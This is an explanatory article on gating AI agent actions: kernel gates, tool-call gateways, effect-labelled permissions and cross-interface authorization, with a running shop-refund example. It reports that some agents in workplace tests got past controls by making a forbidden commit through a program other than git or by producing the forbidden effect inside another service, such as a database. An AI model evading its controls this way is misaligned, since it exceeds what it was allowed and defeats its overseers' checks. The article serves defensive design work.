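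A gate in the kernel doesn't replace one on tool calls. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) compared what different gates check, using a fixed set of seven tool calls and eight other actions, such as writing files and opening network connections. A gateway combined with the agent's own permission checks covered all seven tool calls and none of the other actions. ActPlane covered seven of the other eight actions and no tool calls. The kernel also has less information about each action. It can detect a connection to the shop's payment service, but not whose order the refund is for.

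### Rules about tools and rules about effects

Moving the gate into the kernel does not fix a weakness in ActPlane's rule on commits. The rule names the program `git`, so an agent that makes the same commit with a different program does not trigger it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In the workplace tests, some agents also got past a rule that had correctly identified the forbidden effect. They produced the effect inside another service, for example by changing a database, where ActPlane could not observe it.

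A rule should therefore name the effect it is meant to prevent and cover every tool that can produce it. The shop's cap on refunds should apply to all money returned on an order, whether the agent uses the refund tool, issues store credit or corrects the price.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes software in which a model labels each tool by its consequences, including the type of action and the sensitivity of the data. The permission rules refer to these labels, so they also cover tools added later. If the model can't label a tool confidently, the software asks the user before running it. But a label describes what a tool can do in general, so it doesn't show whether a tool that runs commands is about to delete a file or list it.

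Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, examine each request instead. Their system translates a mouse click, a typed command or a tool call into a standard description of its effect, including who is acting, on what, for whom and how much. It then applies the policy to that description. In their test system, 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces gave 60 routes to cover. An approval is valid for only one route, because a typed command may have different default settings from the equivalent button. The system checks the request again just before the effect takes place, in case the records have changed since the approval.

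Zhu and Wang also used mutation testing. Their checks rejected all 24 mutants with faulty route coverage and all 720 mutants of the code that translates requests. Their guarantees apply only to listed routes, so someone has to update the list whenever the agent gets a new tool. Nobody can list every route in advance for a tool that can run any program, so the shop would have to keep the payment credentials away from that tool and put the final check in the payment service.
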